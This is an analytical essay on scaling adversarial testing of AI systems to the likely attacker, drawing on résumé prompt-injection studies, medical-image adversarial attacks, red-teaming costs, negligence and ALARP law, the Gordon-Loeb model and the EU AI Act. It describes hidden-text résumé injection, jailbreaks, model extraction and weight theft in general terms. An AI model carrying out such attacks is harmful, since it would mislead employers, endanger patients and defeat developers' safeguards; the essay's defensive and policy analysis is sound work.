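# Proportionate security for AI systems: matching adversarial testing to the likely attacker

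## AI systems, their attackers and adversarial testing

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The method comes from computer security, where a team tries to break into a system as a real attacker would and reports any weaknesses it finds. No developer can try every attack, because the possible inputs to a modern system are practically endless and attackers keep inventing new methods. Someone therefore has to decide how much testing is enough, and one way is to consider who would attack the system.

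The likely attacker differs a great deal from one system to the next. In a tool that ranks job applications, for example, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, which reads and writes text) scores résumés against an employer's job description. The obvious attacker is the applicant. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. Its detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for text that the software can read but a human cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. The paper also sets out a threat model, which is a written statement of who might attack a system, why, with what access and by what means. This one assumes an attacker with limited access and knowledge. The applicant controls his own PDF and knows that employers screen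 automatically, but he cannot see the system or send it trial queries.

The 1% is a rough figure. Manual checks put the detector's precision at 86.1%, so if that rate holds for the whole collection, about 280 résumés were wrongly flagged. Zhang and colleagues still call their estimate a lower bound, because the detector also misses cases. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but that result is statistically compatible with up to about 3% of passed résumés containing something hidden, three times the share the detector caught. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that hidden self-promotion reliably raises an applicant's rank when the candidates are of similar quality and few of them cheat. It helps less when candidates differ in quality, although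 a weaker candidate occasionally overtakes a stronger one.

Some AI models triage medical scans, moving the images most likely to show a stroke or a tumour to the top of the radiologist's list. Patients supply the input, but they normally want a correct reading and so have little reason to tamper with it. Other people do have motives to attack such a model: a claimant who needs a diagnosis to show an insurer, an extortionist who would halt the service until the hospital pays, a thief looking for patient records, or a rival company that wants the model. These attackers are inferred from motive rather than from a count of incidents like the hireEZ study. The model can also fail without an attacker. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ from those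 in the training data. They interpret the EU's law as treating such accidents under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Adversarial testing mainly concerns deliberate attacks.

A frontier chat model, one of the most capable on the market and open to anyone with an account, has the widest range of attackers. Some users want answers that the model normally refuses to give, for reasons ranging from curiosity to building a weapon. Strangers can plant text in a web page or email that the model later reads on a user's behalf, making the user the victim. Competitors and intelligence services may want the model itself. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers already use AI systems to help with or automate parts of their attacks on other people's computers.

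### What attackers want, and how they get it

An attacker may want to change what an AI system does, use it for harm, or steal it. A job applicant may want to change how a hiring system ranks candidates. A user who asks a chat model for help with a weapon needs the model to work well, but for a purpose its developer forbids. A rival company may want a copy of the model. The attacker's goal matters because it affects who is harmed. A corrupted ranking hurts the employer and the other applicants, and misuse of a chat model can hurt people who have never used it. Theft hurts the developer first, and then anyone the thief uses the model against.

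*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks a little more finely. It splits changes to a system's behaviour into availability breakdowns, which stop other people from using the system, and integrity violations, which make it produce the output the attacker wants. It calls using a system for harm "misuse enablement". "Privacy compromise" covers stealing, including theft of the model and of personal data that the model learned from or can look up.

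Adversarial examples and data poisoning are two of the main attacks on AI systems, and both apply to nearly every kind of system. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, changing a few pixels might make a model classify a scan with a bleed as healthy. Researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade but, according to Sinha and colleagues, have made little progress against them. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the model's training examples. Developers of large models collect much of their training data from the open internet, where an attacker can plant material.

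Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. These models receive their owner's instructions and other people's text in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an attacker who can get text into the stream can try to override the instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page rather than from the user. Résumé attacks are indirect, though over 90% of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues detected contained no instructions and simply listed extra skills or experience. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening by language model became common. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.

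An attacker can steal a model in two ways. The first is model extraction, in which the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that this method cannot produce an exact copy, but it can sometimes produce a substitute that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy to develop other attacks on the original in private. The second is theft of the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. The attacker might break into a server or recruit an employee. These methods are familiar, and the NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. A thief with the weights can run the model on his own machines and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can no longer limit his queries or close his account.

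### Adversarial testing in practice

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers with no stated qualification to licensed professionals and security specialists. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some exercises set a fixed number of queries. Some organisers paid a flat fee, some offered prizes, and some appealed to the testers' wish to make AI safer. The review covers only published work, so confidential exercises inside companies may differ.

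In computer security, a red-team exercise has several stages. The team and the system's owner first agree on its rules and purpose; the team then scans the system, looks for weaknesses, exploits them and reports. AI red teams have tended to go straight to exploitation. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which described the preparatory stages, and 69 on cybersecurity red teams, none of which described an attack on an AI component. Each group was testing only part of the system, while a real attacker goes for whichever part is weakest. Among other things, Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams estimate, before they begin, what the system's assets are worth and how likely an attacker is to exploit them.

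What does all this cost? Computing is the cheap part:

- The system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which searches automatically for prompt injections, cost about $20 in model fees to train. That leaves out a subscription which covered the most expensive queries. Methods that train an attacking model by trial and error may need 10,000 queries to the target, at more than $100.
- In *AutoRISE* (2026), two automated searches for jailbreaks cost $115.85 together and took about 15 hours. Trying the results on another model added $1 to $3.
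- One search in *AgenticRed* (2026) ran for five days on three graphics processors, for roughly $500 to $1,000.

None of these sums includes wages. At any professional rate, two weeks of one specialist's work costs more than the most expensive of the three searches. Even automated attacks need people to decide what to look for. Feffer and colleagues measured how much that decision matters by rewriting instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and giving each version to the same AI attacker, for 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named a broad area of harm, or one very specific harm, produced more successful attacks than instructions in between. Worked examples were associated with more successes, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Human testers may not respond to wording as an AI attacker does, but the wording of the instructions may be part of the reason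 a test finds nothing.

A security control prevents, detects or limits an attack, whereas a test only shows whether the attack works. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built for hireEZ is a control. It checks each résumé for tiny or camouflaged text and passes anything suspicious to a language model for a verdict, which takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per file. Controls also need testing. When the same researchers tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, two of them caught only 7% and 5% of the manipulated files. The third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. An employer who installed any of the three without testing it first would have had very little protection.

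A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so that anyone can repeat it and compare systems. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for résumé screening, covers nine ways of concealing text and counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed. An adversarial tester has no fixed list and can change approach whenever something looks promising. This makes the results harder to compare, but the tester may find attacks that nobody had listed. Vassilev and colleagues argue that a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks, so the people who propose one should also try to break it. The two methods can overlap, as *ResumeShield* also includes an attacker that adapts.

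### Who is responsible

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. In the wording reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells a résumé ranker is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool in-house can be both.

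High-risk AI systems face the strictest product requirements. Nolte and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain existing safety laws, such as a medical device, or if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area, such as employment. The résumé ranker falls under employment, and the triage model qualifies if it counts as a medical device. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for both, but this requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, changed the timetable, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed areas.

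The chat model comes under separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks beyond the ones they were trained for. Extra duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, typically frontier chat models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes systemic risk as a risk that arises from a model's "high impact capabilities".

### The proportionality argument

A provider in any of these positions has limited staff, time and money, and can use the proportionality argument to justify where it stops testing and adding controls. The argument is that attackers choose their targets, and few will put more into an attack than they have or than they expect to gain. A provider can estimate who is likely to attack its system, what they would gain, and what money, skill, time and access they could bring. Testing and controls are therefore sufficient once a successful attack would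 take more than the likely attackers have or more than it is worth to them, provided that the harm from any remaining attack is tolerable. Further effort would do more good elsewhere. On this reasoning, the maker of a résumé ranker should test thoroughly against hidden text in PDFs but may disregard foreign intelligence services, while the developer of a frontier chat model may not disregard them. The provider records its reasoning and evidence before release, names the attackers it has decided not to defend against, and lists the events that would make it reconsider.

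## What security effort should be proportionate to

A provider that wants "proportionate" security can scale its testing and controls to at least four things: the harm a successful attack would do, the chance that someone will attack, the cost of the next security measure, or its own size. For some AI systems, all four lead to much the same level of effort. When they conflict, the provider has to state which one it means.

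### Harm, likelihood, cost and size

If effort follows harm, the frontier chat model needs the most effort, because in the worst case it helps someone build a weapon. The triage model comes next, since an attack that hides a stroke can kill the patient. The résumé ranker comes last, because an applicant who manipulates it may take an interview from someone better qualified, which is unfair but rarely dangerous. That harm does grow with the number of employers that use the product.

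Ranking the systems by likelihood of attack gives a different order. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found in the hireEZ résumés, about three of every 300 applications for a vacancy would contain hidden text, so the ranker's provider can treat an attack as close to certain. So can the developer of a chat model that anyone may use. The triage model ranks last, because motive is the only reason to expect that anyone would attack it. A provider that considered only likelihood would therefore put the least effort into securing a system whose failure could kill someone.

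If cost decides which security measures to take first, the cheapest come first, whatever they protect. Running the hireEZ detector on the whole collection of résumés, for example, would cost about $20, which is worth spending even to guard against a minor harm. Protection for the other two systems is harder to put a dollar figure on, because it also inconveniences users. A filter that holds back suspicious scans will delay some genuine ones, and a chat model that refuses dangerous requests more often will probably refuse harmless ones more often too.

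The provider's size has little to do with the attack. A small company may well make the triage model, and a missed stroke does the same damage whatever the company's size. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, ignores a company's size and finances when it judges whether the company has done enough to reduce a risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk requirements, does simplify documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". But lighter paperwork does not by itself allow a small provider to sell a system that is easier to attack.

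That leaves harm, likelihood and cost, and judges and economists have proposed several ways of weighing them against one another.

### The negligence formula

The best-known formula comes from a court case over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless.

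In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) reasoned that a vessel owner's duty depends on the probability that the vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the company that owned the vessel should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

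Suppose that a successful attack on an AI system would do EUR 1 million of damage, and that a control costs EUR 20,000. If the control lowers the chance of a successful attack by three percentage points, it prevents an expected EUR 30,000 of damage, and the provider owes it. If it lowers the chance by one point, it prevents only EUR 10,000, and the provider may leave it out. (Few controls remove a risk completely, so the sum has to use the reduction in risk rather than the whole of it.)

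This is close to the proportionality argument, since the precautions a provider owes shrink in proportion to the chance of attack. But L includes injury to other people, as Hand was concerned that a drifting vessel is "a menace to those about her". P also changes with time and place, and he noted that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour. A published recipe for attacking triage models would similarly raise P, and a control that was too burdensome last month might then be required. Hand put no figures into the formula and introduced the algebra only as a possible aid to seeing the idea.

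### Gross disproportion

British law on workplace safety uses the same quantities but weights them in favour of safety. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may omit a measure only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Safety specialists call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

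Under Hand's formula, the provider could leave out the control that costs EUR 20,000 and prevents EUR 10,000 of damage. Under ALARP it probably could not be so confident, because a cost of twice the benefit is not obviously a gross disproportion. HSE believes that the ratio that counts as gross should rise with the risk, but it has no formula for it and expects people to argue from the circumstances and from comparable cases. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that any savings the measure brings to the company should be subtracted from its cost. For example, if a résumé detector also spared recruiters some work, the provider would have to count the detector's cost net of that saving.

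Under ALARP, if several measures are reasonably practicable, HSE expects the company to take the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. HSE counts risks to the public as well as to employees. It also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. That weighting would matter most for the frontier chat model.

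Most companies never do the calculation themselves. They follow good practice that HSE already accepts, and whoever established that practice did the calculation for them. HSE warns, though, that even a practice the whole industry follows may not be good enough. Providers of AI systems have little established practice to follow, whether accepted by HSE or merely common, because red-team exercises still vary so widely.

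A low chance of attack is still a reason to require less of the provider. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a House of Lords case, Lord Jauncey held that the likelihood of a risk has to be weighed against the cost of eliminating it. HSE likewise does not expect companies to consider hazards that are not reasonably foreseeable, and it treats foreseeable but unlikely events, such as earthquakes, according to their consequences. By analogy, a provider could disregard an improbable attacker who would do little damage, but improbability alone would not justify disregarding one who could kill.

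### The Gordon-Loeb model

Hand and the Court of Appeal each looked at particular precautions, but a provider setting a budget also needs to know when to stop adding them. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models this decision. It starts with three numbers: the chance of an attack (t), the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security (v), and the loss if it succeeds (λ). Their product is the expected loss without further spending. Each euro spent makes a successful attack less likely, but achieves less than the euro before. The firm should stop when the next euro would reduce its expected loss by less than a euro.

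To get figures out of the model, one has to assume how quickly security improves with spending. In the simplest version that Gordon and Loeb consider, a firm that spends an amount z lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to v/(az + 1), where a measures how much each euro achieves. Take v = 0.5 and a = 0.00001 per euro. The first EUR 100,000 then halves the chance of success from 50% to 25%, but the next EUR 100,000 lowers it only to about 17%. The best amount to spend is

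z* = (√(v × a × t × λ) − 1) / a

or nothing, if the result is negative. With a certain attack and a loss of EUR 1 million, the product under the root is 5, its root is about 2.236, and the firm should spend about EUR 123,600. Other values give the following results:

| Loss if an attack succeeds | Chance of attack | Expected loss with no further spending | Best amount to spend | Chance that an attack then succeeds |
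|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 1 million | certain | EUR 500,000 | EUR 123,600 | 22% |
| EUR 1 million | one half | EUR 250,000 | EUR 58,100 | 32% |
| EUR 1 million | one tenth | EUR 50,000 | nothing | 50% |
| EUR 10 million | certain | EUR 5 million | EUR 607,100 | 7% |
| EUR 10 million | one tenth | EUR 500,000 | EUR 123,600 | 22% |

The zero in the third row is the clearest example of the proportionality argument. When the chance of attack is one tenth, the first euro of spending saves only 50 cents of expected loss, and later euros save even less. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the chance of attack passes one in five. The system is still not safe at zero spending, since the firm expects to lose EUR 50,000 and an attack would succeed half the time. The zero also applies only to additional spending. Gordon and Loeb allow for measures already in place, so their result does not mean that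 the firm needs no security.

The best amount to spend is zero partly because of the price of protection. If each euro bought ten times as much protection, the best amount to spend against the same unlikely attack would be about EUR 12,400. A provider that omits a control because an attack is unlikely therefore needs to know who might attack, what the control costs and how well it works.

The best amount to spend can also be zero when security is very weak. In another of Gordon and Loeb's examples, systems that are already very vulnerable become extremely expensive to protect. With the same value of a, and a loss of $400,000 after allowing for the chance of attack, spending is worthwhile only if an attack would succeed between roughly 10% and 70% of the time. Above that range, the spending achieves too little to justify its cost. The model covers only how much to spend, but a provider that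 finds its system too costly to protect can also restrict it or decline to release it.

#### The 1/e ceiling

In the first row of the table, the best amount to spend is about a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, including the one used in the table, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the table's version, the maximum is 25%. They left open whether the 37% ceiling held for every formula that met their assumptions.

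Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending as a share of expected loss does not always hold. According to *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006), Hausken had found the first counterexamples earlier that year. They departed considerably from the original model. In some of them, for instance, security improves along a logistic curve, on which early spending achieves little and later spending much more. Willemson then found counterexamples within Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. He began with threats that a firm can eliminate if it spends enough. If the expected loss and the cost of eliminating the threat are both EUR 500,000, the best amount to spend on one of his curves is close to EUR 250,000, or half the expected loss. The result stayed the same when he adjusted the curves so that a little risk always remains, as Gordon and Loeb require. When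 he also dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best amount could approach 100% of the expected loss.

Willemson thought the model had some use, but he objected that nobody had shown that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real system. The same objection applies to the figures in the table, which depend on an invented value of *a*. A provider cannot use the 37% figure as a reason to stop unless it has evidence of how quickly its own controls make attacks fail.

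#### Harm to outsiders

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that the loss in the model is a loss to the firm. For AI systems, much of the harm may fall on other people, such as job applicants, patients or the victims of a weapon. The provider bears these costs only if a court, a regulator or its customers make it pay.

The last two rows of the table illustrate this for a successful attack that costs the provider EUR 1 million and everyone else EUR 9 million. If an attack is certain, the best amount to spend for everyone combined is EUR 607,100, but a provider that counts only its own loss will stop at EUR 123,600. The additional EUR 483,500 would reduce the expected harm to outsiders from about EUR 2 million to about EUR 640,000. It would save the provider only about EUR 153,000, so the provider has no financial reason to spend it.

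When the chance of attack is one tenth, including outsiders' losses raises the best amount to spend from nothing to EUR 123,600. A provider that counts only its own losses can therefore correctly calculate that it should spend nothing, yet leave other people with a risk that was worth reducing. Hand's formula and ALARP avoid this defect because both include injury to others. A provider that claims its security is proportionate to the loss should say whose loss it means.

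Gordon and Loeb also warn against using their model for catastrophic losses or for protecting national and public assets. They assume that a firm is indifferent between a small, certain loss and a small chance of a large one if the average losses are equal. Few people would be indifferent if the large loss were a disaster. The model is therefore a poor guide to the most dangerous misuse of a frontier chat model, even if the losses include harm to outsiders.

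Another limitation is that the model treats the chance of attack as fixed, whatever the firm spends. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate this chance. Real attackers may give up on a system that has become too expensive to break. Willemson noted that security spending can raise the price of an attack, but left the relation between the defender's spending and the attacker's to future research. If spending deters attackers, a low chance of attack may result from good security, and a provider that spends less because attacks seem unlikely could bring the attackers back.

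### Duties to follow the state of the art

All the tests so far require less when an attack is less likely. A duty to follow the "state of the art" depends instead on what current techniques can achieve. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes a draft European Commission request for AI standards, which defined the term as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time". If makers of triage models had an established way of detecting manipulated scans, a strict duty of this kind would require a new provider to use it even if nobody had ever attacked such a model.

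The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act took this strict approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with regard to the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP. After a revision that left no room for economic considerations, certification bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. This history is relevant to the triage model's provider, whose product may count as a medical device.

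Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, in practice, medical device manufacturers could show they had reduced risks as far as possible by proving that their measures were state of the art, a term that seemed to mean something like current good practice in the industry. Under this reading, the duty can demand too little as well as too much. Defences against adversarial examples remain weak, so a provider could match its best competitors and still sell a system that a determined attacker can fool.

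The final Act does not settle how much the likelihood of attack should count. It requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and it uses "appropriate" for many of the measures that providers must take. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, published by Cambridge University Press, proposes to interpret these terms by combining three ideas:

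- Precaution explains the Act's outright bans. Where the possible harm is grave and the science uncertain, the law forbids the practice without waiting for proof.
- Proportionality explains why the Act places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and few or none on the rest.
- Reasonable practicability governs the high-risk systems themselves. Their providers must go on reducing risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

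On this reading, a measure is appropriate unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and the risk a provider may leave in place shrinks as techniques improve. Teichmann suggests that a résumé-screening tool might need only periodic audits and a way to override its decisions, while a system that triages emergency patients might need people who can intervene in real time. A provider may argue that it has done what is practicable if nobody yet knows how to remove a weakness, but that argument probably fails if providers of similar systems have already removed it.

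This is a sensible way to reconcile the two kinds of duty, but it is Teichmann's interpretation and the Act does not spell it out. The article supports its claim that providers may stop at gross disproportion by citing a paper on investment risk, not a provision of the Act or a court ruling. The drafting history offers mixed support. Fraser and Bello y Villarino record that the European Parliament wanted the risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and the final text omits "reasonably". However, lawmakers also dropped the general duty to reduce risks as far as possible. Some of the article's references follow the numbering of earlier drafts, so a provider should check them against the Act before relying on them.

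Until a court or regulator rules on the question, a low chance of attack is a weak reason to leave out a protection that comparable systems already have. It is a better reason not to add protections that those systems lack, provided a successful attack would do little harm.

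## What an attacker stands to gain

The Gordon-Loeb model takes the probability of an attack as given. One way to estimate that probability is to compare the attacker's likely costs and gains. If an attack would cost more than it brings in, most people who could carry it out will not try, however weak the system is.

### The attacker's profit condition

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He argued that a person breaks the law when he expects to do better that way than by using his time and resources for something else. For an attack on a computer system, the condition is

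p × G > C + q × F

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the attacker's gain if it does, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that someone catches and punishes the attacker, and F is the penalty. C includes the attacker's own time, which he could have spent earning money honestly.

A job applicant might have a 3% chance of getting a job that is worth $5,000 more to him than his next-best option. Hidden text in his résumé would raise his chance to 4% if nobody noticed it, but the employer would reject him if it found the text. He therefore gains one percentage point, worth $50, if the text goes unnoticed, and loses his original 3% chance, worth $150, if the employer finds it. Pasting in the text takes almost no effort, so he profits on average as long as the chance of detection is below one in four.

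The three general-purpose detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried would probably not deter the applicant. Two missed nearly every attack, and most of the third's alarms were false, so an employer could hardly reject people because of them. An applicant with no real chance of the job is even harder to deter. He loses nothing if he is caught, so F is zero and even a tiny chance of success is worth a minute's work.

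The condition treats a small chance of a heavy penalty as equal to a large chance of a light one if the average penalty is the same. But Becker pointed out that offenders who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a proportionate increase in its severity. Attackers also act on what they believe about a system, so a detector won't deter them if they haven't heard of it.

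### Why many weak systems are never attacked

Security specialists traditionally assume an attacker who studies one victim and finds the weakest point. The victim then has to guard against every possible attack, which would take an unlimited budget. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, noted that this assumption does not fit the internet. Close to two billion people were online, many without even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in any year.

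Herley argues that the cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of victims. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* illustrates his argument with fraudulent emails, where sending ten million costs little more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to make more from each.

Suppose a mass emailing costs $5,000 to set up and reaches a million people. If one in a thousand falls for it and loses $20, the attacker takes in $20,000, a profit of $15,000. A targeted attacker who spends $50 on each person and fools one in ten must take more than $500 from each victim, on average, to make a profit. If he chose people at random from the same million and took $20 from each one he fooled, he would take in an average of $2 per attempt and lose $48.

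A targeted attacker can make money even when the average target has little, provided wealth is unevenly spread and he can see who has it. Suppose one person in a thousand has $20,000 to steal and the rest have nothing, for an average of $20. If each attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who can pick out the rich makes an average of $1,950 per attempt, while one who cannot loses $48. This is why Herley concluded that a targeted attacker needs value to be both visible and very concentrated.

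*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) extends the argument to attacks that look easy. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learns the name may get into a bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. At a dollar per name, for instance, the search would cost $1 million. If one name in 10,000 opened an account with $1,000 in it, the attacker would collect only $100,000.

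An attacker of this kind faces what Florêncio and Herley call a "sum-of-effort" defence, in which his income depends on how well the whole population protects itself. One careless person does not make the attack profitable, so careless people often escape harm.

This supports the proportionality argument, but only for attackers who need to make money. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* limits its claim to financially motivated crime against ordinary internet users, but still treats the traditional model as appropriate in "high-assurance settings". The weights of a frontier chat model belong in such a setting. They are enormously valuable, and the few companies that hold them are publicly known, so the fact that millions of home computers are never attacked is no reason for a developer to think the weights are safe.

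An attack on an AI product can also be worth more because many customers use the same model. Once somebody finds wording that moves a résumé up the ranking, other applicants can copy it at no extra cost and use it with every employer that bought the product. If the trick is worth $50 to one applicant, it is worth $50,000 to a thousand of them, and its inventor could sell it for $10 a copy. A provider that considers one applicant at a time would underestimate how much finding the weakness is worth. A model that one hospital trained for its own use is a less valuable target in this respect, because the attacker may have to start again at the next hospital.

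### Medical imaging as a test case

An early analysis based on the attacker's incentives came from medicine. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) combined an experiment on medical image classifiers with an account of who might want to fool them. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) developed the argument in *Science*. Finlayson told Axios that the question was one of incentives, and that it arises when the person submitting the data has a different goal from the system's owner (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

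The experiment tested models that detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. On unaltered images the models were right 91%, 95% and 88% of the time. When the researchers had full access to the models, they could reduce accuracy to zero on all three tasks by making changes to the images that were too small to see. When they prepared the changes on a separate model of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01% for the eye images, 15% for the chest X-rays and 38% for the mole images. The attacks were therefore feasible, which left the question of who would gain from them.

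The two papers describe several people with something to gain:

| Who could alter the input | What depends on the model's output | The gain |
|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure | Whether the insurer pays to remove a mole | Fees for unnecessary operations |
| A company testing a cancer drug | Whether the regulator accepts that tumours shrank | Approval of the drug |
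| An insurer that must cover eye surgery after a positive result | How many patients qualify | Surgery it does not have to pay for |
| A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid | Whether the insurer's risk model allows the prescription | Treatment for the patient |

These cases are hypothetical, but the financial incentives are real. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug brings in as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval. They also cite a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and was sentenced to 22 years in prison.

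A long prison sentence makes the penalty, F, very large, but the expected penalty also depends on q, the chance of being caught. Specialists often disagree about difficult images, so a dishonest doctor could choose to alter only borderline cases, where a reviewer would have no clear right answer to compare with the model's. Such an attack would be almost impossible to prove, so the expected penalty would be small even if the sentence were long.

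The attacker would also look for a simpler method before altering any pixels. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that requires a classifier to confirm that a mole is cancerous. Fraudsters respond by submitting pictures of other patients' moles. They have reason to alter the patient's own picture only after the insurer starts checking that each picture shows the right patient. If a provider sees no sophisticated attacks, that may mean only that simple ones still work.

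In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues reported that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, though cruder manipulation was extremely common. They put medical fraud at $250 billion. Much of it consists of upcoding, in which a doctor or hospital bills for a more expensive service than the one it provided. Some practices are harder to condemn. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the diseases that make up "metabolic syndrome" rather than for the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse claims that combined the syndrome with obesity. Each code would be true, but the doctor would have chosen them to get past the insurer's checks.

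One inexpensive control would be to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that an investigator could detect later changes. But this would not help if the doctor interfered with the view before taking the picture, and sometimes turning the camera is enough to change the result. Finlayson and colleagues also worried that rules written before anyone knew how hospitals would use these models might target the wrong attackers and slow down useful products.

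An attacker's gain from fooling the triage model depends on the decision its output informs. If the model only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, a dishonest doctor could bill for little extra by fooling it. If an insurer began to require the model's output as proof that a patient needed further treatment, the doctor would immediately have a financial reason to fool it. This could happen without any change to the model, so the provider needs to know how its customers use the results.

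### Billing and forged images since 2019

Since then, the argument in American health care has mainly been about billing codes. Hospitals earn more for an admission if they record complications. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and by 4.2 percentage points in the rest.

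The study then checked whether treatment had risen along with diagnoses. Among hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth had risen by 30% or more, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

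Wennberg and colleagues note that the increase coincided with the spread of AI tools that write up consultations and suggest billing codes. They did not compare hospitals that used the tools with hospitals that did not, so the study cannot show that AI caused the increase. Selecting the hospitals with the fastest growth also guarantees a large rise in that group. Some of them may have under-recorded anaemia before, since they started at 4.0% and the other hospitals at 7.9%. Under-recording would not explain why they ended well above the others, or the result of the audit.

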